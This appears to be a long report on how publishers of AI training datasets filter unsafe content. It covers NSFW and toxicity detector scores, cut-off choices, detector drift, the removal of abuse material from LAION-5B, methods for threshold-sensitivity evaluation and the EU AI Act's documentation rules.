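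- **Tülu 3.** *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, drew on 241,307 WildChat prompts from conversations with GPT-4. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, the release held about 254,000 such conversations. The Tülu team had also dropped empty messages and some keywords, which could account for most of the difference, so its pool probably still included the flagged conversations. The inference would fail if GPT-4's users triggered the detectors unusually rarely.
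- **UserLM-8b.** *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained this earlier user simulator on data it describes as 478,498 English conversations. That number alone does not settle which version it was.

Readers should not have to work out from row counts whether a model was trained on toxic text, when adding the word "full" or "non-toxic" to the description of the training data would make it clear.

### Nobody has counted

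No study appears to have counted how often dataset users accept the tag, version or cut-off a publisher provides. Birhane and colleagues' argument starts from the claim that users may filter on what they are given, and the support for that claim therefore comes from cases like these.

Downstream users did not always adopt a cut-off just because the publisher had mentioned it. Developers who had LAION's raw scores chose 0.1, 0.2 and 0.98 rather than 0.5, the value in LAION's own statistics. Users more often accepted the publisher's choice when it came in a ready-to-use form, such as a recommended value, a filtering recipe or a version with the toxic conversations already removed.

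Published cases probably understate how often teams keep a default, because teams have a reason to mention an unusual cut-off but may leave NVIDIA's setting at 0.5 without realising they have made a choice. *Haste Makes Waste?* also notes that developers of image generators usually disclose little about their training data.

A rough count of how often each version is used would not be difficult for datasets released in two versions. Hugging Face displays monthly downloads, so a researcher could compare the figures for the full and non-toxic versions of WildChat-4.8M, then check a sample of papers to see which version each team used and whether it said why. Only the developers could supply the numbers for cut-offs inside private training pipelines.

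## Publishing raw scores: what it has made possible and what it risks

LAION-5B's raw scores let Stability AI change its cut-off within weeks and let Birhane and colleagues run an analysis that was impossible with LAION-400M's tags. Other publishers have since released scores, but some deleted the highest-scoring items before release, which leaves users much less to choose from.

DiffusionDB, MONET and COYO-700M all include NSFW scores. *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2022) documents the last of these, a collection of 747 million image-text pairs that the South Korean company Kakao Brain took from Common Crawl. RedPajama-V2, a collection of more than 100 billion web documents from the American company Together AI, includes cruder measurements. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the collection.

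| Dataset | What it publishes about unsafe content | What the publisher removed first | Advice on cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | One score per image and one per prompt | Nothing | Choose your own |
| COYO-700M | Scores from two image detectors | Images above 0.5 on either detector, and captions with listed words | None |
| MONET | Scores from one of its three detectors | Images that any of the three flagged | None |
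| RedPajama-V2 | A count of listed words, and whether the website is on a blocklist | Nothing | Depends on the use, but sample code rejects any page with a listed word |

### Scores for what is left

Kakao Brain ran two public NSFW detectors, OpenNSFW2 and GantMan, and published both scores for the images it kept. As with DataComp, users can tighten the cut-off but not loosen it, and nobody can tell from the release how many harmless images Kakao Brain removed.

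MONET's users have even less information. *MONET* describes releasing the score from Bumble's detector for every image, but not the score from the team's own NSFW detector. For watermarks, the team published the scores from both detectors it used. A user who suspects that the team's own NSFW detector was too strict cannot see which of the remaining images came close to its cut-off. The paper does include histograms of the scores with the cut-offs marked, so readers can see the distribution on both sides.

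Deletions also accumulate when one dataset draws on another. About 18.5 million of MONET's 103.8 million images came from COYO, so they had already passed Kakao Brain's two detectors before MONET's team applied three more. Even if that team restored everything its own filters had rejected, the images Kakao Brain deleted would still be missing.

Wang and colleagues deleted nothing from DiffusionDB for being NSFW, though the chat server's moderators had removed some images before the team collected the rest. However, the release gives only the higher of a prompt's toxicity and sexual-explicitness scores, so a user cannot use them to filter out threats but keep erotica. Images that Stable Diffusion had blurred get a score of 2.0, which is a code rather than a probability, so averaging the column without excluding them gives too high a figure.

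### A word count instead of a verdict

Weber and colleagues kept RedPajama-V2's raw text and attached 46 measurements to many of the documents, so that users could rebuild C4's filter or write their own. Only two of the measurements concern harmful content, and neither comes from a toxicity detector. One counts how often a page uses words from C4's list of obscene words, and the other records whether the page's website appears on a public blocklist.

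Even so, a count is more useful than C4's yes-or-no decision. A RedPajama user could allow two listed words, or divide the count by the page's length, which the release also records. Dividing by length would give a 3,000-word medical article with one listed word a much lower score than a 30-word advert with one, so the filter would penalise long pages less. Because the text is still there, a user with enough computing power could also run a toxicity detector on it.

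The measurements cover only 32.8 billion of the 113 billion documents, those whose wording most resembles Wikipedia's. According to Together AI's *FAQ* (2024), the company provides only the text of the other 80 billion. Pages in dialect or slang, which filters misjudge most often, may well be more common among the documents without measurements.

Weber and colleagues also trained small language models on versions of the data filtered in different ways. Average benchmark scores at the smaller model size ranged only from 35.3% to 37.6%, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ranged from 31 to 90 on one varied collection. Their statement that filtering can lead to "wildly different model performance" therefore fits the perplexity results better than the benchmark scores. None of the runs changed only the rule on listed words, so they do not show how loosening it would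 affect a model.

### People who want the unsafe items

A column of NSFW scores helps people find sexual images as well as avoid them. In the Hugging Face discussion *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, the user mattmdjaga mentions needing NSFW images, excluding illegal ones, and finding punsafe "quite useful" for that. Such a user may have a good reason, because anyone who builds a detector needs examples of what it should detect. Zheng and colleagues, for example, trained their moderation model on flagged conversations. Others want to train generators of explicit images, and many publishers would rather not help them.

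Tags can also help someone collect unsafe images, but less efficiently than scores. Anyone could select the images that Schuhmann marked as NSFW in LAION-400M instead of dropping them, but only about 5% of those were unsafe. Sorting by a good score would give a collection with a much higher share of unsafe images, so publishing scores does add to the risk.

How much publishing the scores adds depends on what people can already do without them. LAION's detector and both of COYO's are public, and anyone can run them on images from Common Crawl. If the scores were withheld, a determined person would mostly just need some computing time to reproduce them. The objection to publishing is more serious if the publisher has a precise private detector for some narrow kind of harmful image, because its scores would give people something they could not easily produce themselves.

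Publishers can also restrict who gets the data. LAION put its 2024 release behind a form that asks users to state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. Users can give false answers, but the form discourages casual browsing.

### Numbers with too many decimals

In COYO's documentation, a picture of a dog in a field of orange flowers has an OpenNSFW2 score of about 0.0003 and a GantMan score of about 0.033, about a hundred times higher. Both scores indicate a safe image, but the detectors' scales evidently differ, and Kakao Brain applied the same cut-off of 0.5 to both.

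In a similar example from DiffusionDB, a prompt for a watercolour of a keeshond puppy has an NSFW score of 0.155. The prompt would count as unsafe at a cut-off of 0.1, which DataComp and WildChat used with Detoxify.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this objection, about Perspective, in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and argue that its scores do not correspond to how severe a text is, how common such texts are or how much raters agree about it. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, scaled the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores were correct for that collection, Elkan's correction for the base rate would turn a score of 0.7 into a 16% probability of toxicity among Yue's news comments, of which 7.6% were toxic. Hartmann and colleagues give 0.7 as an example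 of a cut-off researchers adopt without much justification.

Some of the other problems they collect are harder to correct:

- Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation omits. A team that submitted whole web pages would have filtered them by their opening sentences.
- It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so one cut-off cannot suit a multilingual dataset.
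- On tweets by members of the US Congress, no cut-off brought its scores close to human judgements of incivility. The best combined score for precision and recall was 0.33 out of 1.

Replacing the score with a tag would fix none of these problems and would hide the evidence of them, since users could not tell from a "safe" tag that the Hindi insult had scored 0.10. Publishers could make the scores less misleading by rounding them to two decimals, naming the detector and describing what items at 0.3 or 0.7 tend to look like. These steps would not help with the congressional tweets, where the detector measures the wrong thing.

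### Scores that go out of date

A detector's owner can retrain it, after which the same text gets a different score. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences that researchers use to provoke toxic output from language models. Its creators had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020 and had picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same sentences again in February 2023:

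| Perspective score | Sentences, 2020 scores | Sentences, 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A user who dropped everything above 0.75 would have removed a quarter of the collection with the old scores and 5% with the new ones. The collection splits each sentence into a prompt and its continuation, and the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

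The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a benchmark then about six months old, had ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same saved outputs, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The team found no announcement from Perspective that would explain shifts of this size.

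This is a weakness of published scores, especially for someone who merges datasets. A developer who filters one collection scored in 2020 and another scored in 2023 at the same cut-off is applying two different standards. Tags made from those scores would have the same problem, but the developer couldn't adjust for it, whereas scores allow a rough adjustment. In the table, a cut-off of 0.75 on the old scores removes 25,000 sentences and one of 0.5 on the new scores removes 24,947. The two filters are about equally strict, though they won't remove all the same sentences.

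Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of scoring. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model, to see whether the detector has changed. A dataset publisher could do the same with a few thousand items. Changes to a detector are less of a problem when anyone can download it, as with LAION's, because a user can keep the original version and run it on new images.

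Nobody outside Google can do that with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another tool. From January 2027, developers will not be able to apply the cut-offs that Longpre and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues tested to any new text. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data.

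The alternatives to Perspective also have problems. Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name, and the problems with Perspective began with that kind of change.

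Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with identifiers for the texts but not the texts themselves. Researchers can use the scores to compare a new detector with Perspective after the shutdown. They can make the comparison at any cut-off, whereas tags would have limited them to one.

### Users who take the default

Choosing a cut-off takes time and some expertise. RedPajama-V2's 46 columns of measurements alone fill 28 terabytes, and few small teams will study them before training. Researchers who had Perspective's raw scores often chose cut-offs poorly. According to Hartmann and colleagues, they turned the scores into yes-or-no labels at cut-offs that varied from study to study and often went unreported.

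Publishers who decline to recommend a filter can still end up setting a default. Together AI advises that the best filtering depends on the intended use and that nobody should train on RedPajama-V2 as it comes. But *RedPajama-Data-v2* (2023), its post announcing the dataset, includes sample code for C4's rules, which rejects any page with even one listed word. A hurried developer will probably copy that code and so apply the word-list filter that Dodge and colleagues advised against, even though Together AI went to great trouble to avoid imposing one.

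Publishing scores can also pass responsibility to a dataset's users. Byeon and colleagues warn that COYO may contain inappropriate material and make the user fully responsible for any problems it causes. They recommend further cleaning before commercial use but do not suggest a cut-off for it.

Publishing a recommended cut-off beside the score is a good answer to both complaints. The publisher has usually seen more of the data than any user will, and can check the cut-off once for everyone who downloads the dataset. A recommendation also gives a starting point to people who would otherwise not filter at all. The publisher should state what the cut-off is meant to remove and how much data will be lost. For example, "Use 0.45 to remove most sexual images, and expect to lose 3% of the dataset" would help a developer of a children's product, or of a medical one, decide whether to look for a different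 value.

Most users will probably accept the recommended cut-off, so a badly chosen one could do almost as much damage as a badly made tag. It would be easier to correct, however, because the publisher would only have to edit one line of documentation.

### Illegal content

Child sexual abuse material needs separate treatment because no user may choose to keep it. In December 2023, David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported finding it in LAION-5B in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. LAION-5B contains links to images, not the images themselves, and the audit confirmed 1,008 links to known or likely abuse images, about one in every 5.8 million links. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) presented the case as an extreme example of a wider problem, that AI developers often lack clear records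 of their training data or do not share them.

The published NSFW scores helped Thiel's team decide which links to check first in its audit. The service that checked links against known abuse images accepted about five a second by default, and at that rate the whole dataset would have taken some 37 years. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel calls the scores "definitely helpful to this research". The team did not view the images, and a Canadian child-protection organisation verified the matches. Thiel adds that the audit was possible only because LAION was open about its data, and suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees.

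Thiel says that developers trained the first widely used versions of Stable Diffusion on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, including images that the detector had rated as very probably NSFW. Filtering on the published scores would have removed those images and most of the abuse images too. This is perhaps the best argument for recommending a cut-off, since the scores were available and the developers did not act on them.

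LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had heard about the report from the press, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Repairing the dataset was awkward, because a public record of the removed links would have served as a directory of abuse images. Withdrawing the dataset did not affect models already trained on it, which Thiel considers the source of most of the harm.

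To repair the dataset, LAION obtained more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations. A hash is a short code computed from a file or link, and identical files have identical hashes, so LAION could find matches without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported. LAION calls this number an upper bound, and many of the links were probably already dead. But the bound covers only material that the organisations knew about, and even a tiny change to an image changes its hash. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the audit had found.

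LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Both versions leave out the matched links, and each applies a further filter:

| Version | Further filter | Pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Research | punsafe above 0.95 and suspicious keywords | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Research-safe | also everything with punsafe above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |

The two versions serve different users, as Birhane and colleagues had asked, though with a choice of two cut-offs instead of a free one. (Re-LAION-5B has about 320 million fewer pairs than the original, more than either filter removed, and LAION does not explain the rest.)

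Even the research version omits about 29,000 pairs for every link that matched a hash. Some were removed as a precaution against abuse images that nobody had listed yet. Removing so many also keeps the missing links from serving as a directory of abuse images, because anyone who compares the old and new versions finds millions of them, nearly all harmless. People who built datasets from LAION-5B can make the same comparison and delete the missing links from their own data.

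LAION concluded that current filters alone cannot reliably keep abuse material out, and it advises other dataset builders to work with child-protection organisations. LAION reports in its log that 92 items from Thiel's audit scored below 0.95, which supports this conclusion. Thiel says LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-protection organisation while building the original dataset.

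### What to delete and what to score

Publishers should use expert lists to help find and delete illegal material before release, and should not publish any score for how likely an item is to be illegal. Such a score would help people who want the material find it, and no legitimate user needs it to set a cut-off. Publishers will also have to remove some legal images, because neither people nor detectors can always tell a person's age from a picture.

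The case for deletion is nearly as strong when keeping an item in circulation harms a particular person. Thiel found many intimate images in LAION-5B that the people in them had probably never agreed to share. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links that it believed exposed private information about children, and LAION removed every match even though it could confirm only some of them. An NSFW score helps little here because it measures what a picture shows, not whether the person in it consented. Publishers need to give people a way to request removal, such as the form Wang and colleagues provide for DiffusionDB.

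Most of what NSFW and toxicity detectors flag is legal and not private, such as lawful pornography, nude paintings, insults, reclaimed slurs, and medical pages with a rude word. Developers have good reasons to disagree about this material, so publishers should keep it, with raw scores and a recommended cut-off. A publisher that can't or won't host it could still publish how many items it deleted in each score band. If Kakao Brain had added a small table of these counts to COYO's documentation, users would know how many images it removed at 0.55 and how many at 0.95.

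## What a threshold-sensitivity evaluation would contain

Counts by score band would show how much a filter removed at each level of the scale, but not how much of the removed material was harmless. To find that out, someone has to review a sample of it, which is the first stage of a threshold-sensitivity evaluation. In the second stage, the publisher trains small models on the data that remains after filtering at several different cut-offs.

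### Labelling a sample from each score band

Once the publisher has deleted known illegal material, the first stage could go like this:

1. Score every item with a named version of a detector, and divide the items into bands whose edges are the cut-offs under test.
2. Draw a random sample from each band. Several people label each item without seeing its score. They record whether it is unsafe, what kind of content it shows, its language, and the apparent gender and age of anyone pictured.
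3. Multiply the unsafe share of each sample by the number of items in its band.
4. For each cut-off, add up the unsafe items in the bands below it, which stay in the dataset, and the harmless items in the bands above it, which go.
5. Repeat the sums for each category of content, each language and each group of people.

If band $b$ holds $N_b$ items and a share $p_b$ of its sample is unsafe, a cut-off $t$ leaves about $U(t)$ unsafe items in the dataset and removes about $H(t)$ harmless ones:

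$$U(t) = \sum_{b \text{ below } t} N_b\, p_b \qquad\qquad H(t) = \sum_{b \text{ above } t} N_b\,(1-p_b)$$

Here is an invented example with a million images:

| Score | Images | Share unsafe | Unsafe images | Harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 899,100 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 60,000 | 3% | 1,800 | 58,200 |
| 0.5 to 0.98 | 30,000 | 30% | 9,000 | 21,000 |
| Above 0.98 | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |

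Adding up the bands gives the results for each cut-off:

| Cut-off | Unsafe images left | Harmless images removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 80,200 | 20% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 22,000 | 45% | 87% |
| 0.98 | 11,700 | 1,000 | 90% | 43% |

The weighting in step 3 matters a great deal, as it does for DiffusionDB's hand labels. If the publisher pooled 1,000 labelled images from each band without weighting them, recall at the 0.5 cut-off would appear to be 97% instead of 87%.

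To choose a cut-off, a user needs to know what each step towards a stricter one costs:

| Change of cut-off | Extra unsafe images removed | Extra harmless images removed | Harmless images lost per unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter to 0.98 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.98 to 0.5 | 9,000 | 21,000 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 1,800 | 58,200 | 32 |

The children's-story developer would give up four harmless images to remove one unsafe image, and so should set the cut-off at 0.5. The stock-photo developer minds losing a harmless image more than keeping an unsafe one, and should set it at 0.98.

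This applies the earlier trade-off rule without calibrated scores. In this dataset, only 3% of the images scored between 0.1 and 0.5 are unsafe, so the children's-story developer's original cut-off of 0.2 would probably remove far more harmless images than the developer meant to give up. Narrower score bands would let the developer choose a cut-off more precisely.

### Why the lowest band needs the most labels

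Suppose the labellers check 3,000 images from the lowest band and find none unsafe. The true unsafe share could still be about 0.1%, because at that rate a sample of 3,000 would contain no unsafe images about 5% of the time. In a band of 900,000, that would be 900 unsafe images. In general, if none of $n$ sampled images is unsafe, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe share is about $3/n$. If the labellers checked only 500 images and found none unsafe, the limit would be 0.6%, or 5,400 images, which is twice the total number of unsafe images that the 0.5 cut-off misses in the example.

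The top band is much easier. There, 500 labels would fix the number of unsafe images to within about 260 of the true 9,000.

Neyman allocation, a standard formula in survey statistics, divides a fixed number of labels among the bands in proportion to $N_b\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)}$. The publisher has to guess the unsafe shares $p_b$ first, perhaps from a small pilot. In the example, about 3,100 of the 6,000 labels would go to the lowest band, 1,100 to the next, 1,500 to the third and 300 to the top one. The estimate for the lowest band would still be rough. If three of 3,000 labeled images were unsafe, the 95% interval for the number of unsafe images in the whole band would run from about 190 to 2,600.

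The publisher could run a second detector on the lowest band, label many of the images it flags and fewer of the rest, and weight the two groups separately. If the second detector finds most of what the first one missed, this gives a much tighter estimate from the same number of labels.

Reporting results by language or group takes still more labels. A publisher who wants equally precise estimates of missed content in ten languages needs roughly ten times as many. Finding out whose harmless images a filter removes takes fewer labels, because the upper bands are small. In the example, the 0.5 cut-off removes 40,000 images, and a sample of 1,000 of them would give a fairly good estimate of the share of harmless ones that are pictures of women. The publisher could then compare this with the share of pictures of women among the images that stay.

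### Training models at several cut-offs

The second stage would follow Longpre and colleagues' toxicity experiment, with one model trained on the unfiltered data and one for each cut-off. Strict cut-offs leave less data, which complicates the comparison. To handle this in DataComp, Gadre and colleagues fix the number of examples a model sees in training, so it makes two passes over a dataset of 6.4 billion pairs, or four over one of 3.2 billion. As a further control, a publisher could delete the same number of items at random, to separate the effect of losing unsafe items from that of losing data. A different detector from the one used for filtering should judge the models' output.

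Training a model on the data a filter removes can also reveal problems with the filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes building FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. The team initially removed near-duplicates across all its snapshots of the web at once, which deleted 90% of one old snapshot. Training models on each part showed that the deleted 90% was better than the 10% they had kept, which was full of adverts and lists of keywords. The team then changed its method.

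The computing time the second stage needs depends mostly on the size of the models. Gadre and colleagues estimate that a single DataComp training run takes between 4 and 40,000 GPU-hours. A publisher who tested three cut-offs and the unfiltered data, with five runs of each to average out random variation, would need 20 runs, or 80 GPU-hours at the smallest scale and 800,000 at the largest.

Small training runs may be enough for some purposes, since Gadre and colleagues found that filtering methods ranked in much the same order at every scale. But they measured how well models classified and retrieved images, so the finding may not hold for unsafe output. Mohri and colleagues' results for text also give some reason for caution, because most of the filters that helped their smallest model eventually limited the performance of larger ones.

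### FineWeb-Edu's test of cut-offs

No publisher appears to have carried out both stages for an NSFW or toxicity filter. Some have done parts of them for other kinds of filter, and FineWeb-Edu probably comes closest on the training side.

FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a detector rated as educational. To build the detector, the team used a large language model, Llama 3, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small model on 410,000 of these ratings and kept the rest to test it. Running it on all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours.

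The team then compared several thresholds and chose a cut-off of 3, which best balanced scores on knowledge and reasoning tests against scores on other tests, such as one of common sense. This kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. In a larger comparison, a model trained on the filtered text scored 57% on a set of science questions, while one trained on unfiltered FineWeb scored 46%.

The team also examined how the filter changed the mix of text. It favoured education and history, and reduced business, entertainment and travel. The paper reports that models trained on unfiltered FineWeb were better at predicting tweets in African American English, so filtering made models worse at predicting the writing of at least one group.

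The main text does not give results for the rejected cut-offs, so a developer who cares more about common sense than science questions can't tell whether a cut-off of 2 would have been better. It reports an F1 score of 82% (a combination of precision and recall) at the chosen cut-off, but this measures agreement with Llama 3 rather than with people. Because the team also released unfiltered FineWeb, users can still recover the pages that the filter removed.

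*FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) applies a similar idea to single lines of text. The team calibrated a quality detector on held-out examples, scored every line in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, and published a histogram of a million scores in ten bands. Lower scores mean poorer quality. About 8% of lines scored below 0.5 and 25% below 0.9, so users can estimate how much text a different cut-off would remove. Birhane and colleagues' Hate Content Rate curve provides similar information for captions, but neither the histogram nor the curve shows how many removals are mistakes.

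### BigScience's tool for native speakers

BigScience, an international research project, built a multilingual text collection called ROOTS and used it to train the language model BLOOM. For the part of ROOTS from Common Crawl, the project asked native speakers of 13 languages to choose the filter cut-offs. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes the tool they used, which showed how much text each filter removed and which documents it affected.

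One filter was designed to catch pornographic spam by measuring the proportion of a page's words that appeared on a list. Contributors wrote the list for their own language. The project asked them to leave out general sexual vocabulary and to miss some spam rather than remove good pages, which avoids the worst fault of C4's word list.

Together, the filters removed 17.2% of documents in English, 5.2% in Basque and 48.8% in Bengali. BigScience published the cut-offs, the code and the share removed in each language. It did not report how many of the removed Bengali pages were spam, so readers can't tell whether the Bengali web was unusually bad or the cut-offs unusually strict.

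Some evidence suggests that the tool did not always lead to sensible choices. *CulturaX* (2023), which describes another multilingual collection, reports that some of BigScience's cut-offs lay almost outside the range of values in the data, so those filters removed almost nothing. The tool had shown each speaker only a few thousand documents. *CulturaX* also describes recruiting experienced speakers for every language as too expensive, and bases its cut-offs on percentiles of the data instead. This method is cheap and ensures that every filter removes something, but it removes a similar share of documents whether a language's web pages are mostly good or mostly spam.

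### ORES: error rates at any cut-off

The best precedent for reporting errors comes from Wikipedia. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a service that scored edits by how likely they were to be damaging. Volunteers who hunt for vandalism used the scores to decide which edits to check.

At first the ORES team published error rates at three cut-offs. The designers of one Wikipedia feature then needed eight more, and each one meant extra work for the team. The team therefore let users find a cut-off with a short query, such as one for the highest recall with a precision of at least 90%. ORES returned the cut-off with its precision, recall, false positive rate and filter rate, which is the share of edits that nobody would need to check.

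The figures below are for damaging edits on English Wikipedia. The first two rows come from *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017), a post by Halfaker on Wikimedia's developer site, Phabricator. The other rows come from an earlier discussion there, *Fine-tune and finalize ORES score ranges for the Quality and Intent filters* (2016), so they may describe an older version of the model.

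| Cut-off | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 13% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 84% |
| 0.85 | 55% | 30% |
| 0.94 | 90% | 8% |

A bot that undoes edits automatically needs a threshold like the one in the last row, while volunteers who want to see nearly all vandalism need the one in the first row, 0.09. Few people would guess that number from the scale alone. Halfaker warns in the post that a score of 0.955 does not mean the edit has a 95.5% chance of being damaging.

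ORES also dealt with changing detectors. The 2017 post shows that, for the same kind of model, recall at a cut-off of about 0.148 was 91% in the old output and 84% in the new. To handle such shifts, Wikipedia's software stored the goal that the cut-off had to meet instead of the cut-off itself. When the model's version changed, the software queried ORES for a new cut-off that met the same goal.

Volunteers helped the team find mistakes that overall error rates would have hidden. Italian Wikipedians set up a page for reporting harmless edits that ORES had flagged, and within hours they began sorting the reports by theme. One theme was corrections to the verb "to have". The model treated "ha", which is Italian for "has", as laughter, a common sign of vandalism. The team removed "ha" from the Italian word list, and the model clearly improved.

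A dataset publisher could release the labelled sample, with each item's score, band and labels, instead of running a service like this. Anyone could then calculate the error rates at any cut-off in a spreadsheet. Releasing each labeller's answers separately would also let users apply their own definition of "unsafe".

### Results that do not carry over

An evaluation can mislead people who apply its results to different data. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports a test of FineWeb-Edu's detector on Portuguese pages at the usual cut-off of 3. The detector's F1 score was 0.48, compared with 0.82 in FineWeb's own English test. A detector trained on Portuguese pages scored 0.77.

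The true result may be worse than 0.48 suggests. The paper gives the English detector a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.50. If each figure is an average of the score for pages that should pass and the score for pages that should fail, a detector that failed every page would get almost the same figures, provided that about 91% of the pages should have failed. The paper's other results look like averages of this kind. A developer who trusted the English evaluation could therefore have ended up with hardly any Portuguese text. A detector trained on English can be expected to do badly in another language, but a user could not tell that from the 82% figure.

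Wikimedia has since replaced ORES. In *Set the thresholds Revert Risk models to be used*, the developers who set up its successor wrote that they hoped for a single cut-off for all wikis. BigScience's experience suggests that a single cut-off would be hard to set well, at least for filters that count words.

The same thing can happen within one language when a user takes only part of a dataset. Suppose a developer selects fashion photographs from the invented dataset, and 10,000 of them score between 0.5 and 0.98. According to the published table, 30% of images in this band are unsafe, so the developer expects that removing the band would discard 7,000 harmless images, or 2.3 for each unsafe one. But if the detector scores harmless photographs of women in swimwear too high, perhaps only 5% of these photographs are unsafe. Removing them would then discard 9,500 harmless images, or 19 for each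 unsafe one.

The developer can check this by labelling 100 photographs from the band. About 30 would be unsafe in the first case and about 5 in the second. A publisher should therefore describe the sample it labelled and recommend a similar small check to anyone using a different mix of data.

### What documentation rules require

None of the common documentation schemes requires a publisher to name the detector, its version, the cut-off or the error rates.

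Datasheets, such as the one for LAION-5B, are voluntary questionnaires with questions about how the makers cleaned and labelled the data and whether the software they used is available. A publisher can state a cut-off in reply, but a general answer is also acceptable. Croissant is a metadata format that lets software read a dataset's structure. It can record that a column called punsafe holds decimal numbers, and an optional extension can hold notes on preprocessing and annotation tools. Croissant has no required field for a cut-off or an error rate.

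The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, but not dataset publishers, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use.

The form's section on removing illegal content calls only for a "general description of measures taken", such as keywords and classifiers. It exempts details of business practices and trade secrets. The section doesn't cover lawful pornography or most insults, so many NSFW and toxicity filters fall outside it.

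Another field comes closer, requiring developers to name every large public dataset they used and, if they used only part of one, to describe their general approach to selecting that part. A developer who trained only on LAION-5B images with a punsafe score below 0.1 could probably meet this requirement by writing "We removed unsafe images", without giving the cut-off.

Many developers were slow to publish even these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found five, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each summary on how well the developer had answered the Commission's questions. Two of the five, for the Swiss model family Apertus and the image generator Bria 3.2, got full marks for the section on data processing. The Commission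 doesn't ask for error rates in that section, so a summary can evidently get full marks there without reporting any.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had assessed 39 summaries by then, according to its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80. Mätzler (2026) reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August.

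A similar law in California calls for a "high-level summary" of training data. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

The Commission can revise its form to include one extra line per filter, giving the detector, version, cut-off and share of data removed. This would reveal little that a competitor could use. Developers might object more strongly to publishing error rates, because many have probably never measured them.

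### Who should pay

The publisher is the natural party to pay for the labelling, because one evaluation serves everyone who downloads the dataset. The labelling need not cost much. Halfaker and Geiger consider ten edits a minute a fast pace for spotting obvious vandalism. At that pace, one person could label 6,000 images in ten hours, and having three people label every image would take thirty hours of work in total. Harder cases, extra languages and training for the labellers would add to the hours. Halfaker and Geiger also point out that moderation work can be traumatic, so the publisher should budget for breaks and support.

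Some publishers are non-profits with little money, but their users and sponsors often have more. Birhane and colleagues note that Stability AI was one of LAION-5B's sponsors. A few days of labelling would have cost a tiny fraction of what it cost to train Stable Diffusion, and could have shown the company how many harmless portraits its cut-off of 0.1 would remove.

Training models at several cut-offs is harder to fund, and a small publisher shouldn't have to do it alone. Companies that train large models on public datasets presumably compare filters already, and they could publish results for the cut-offs they rejected as well as the one they used. Public funders could pay for larger comparisons. A publisher who can afford only one stage should choose the labels, because they can show large differences between cut-offs that a few small training runs might miss.
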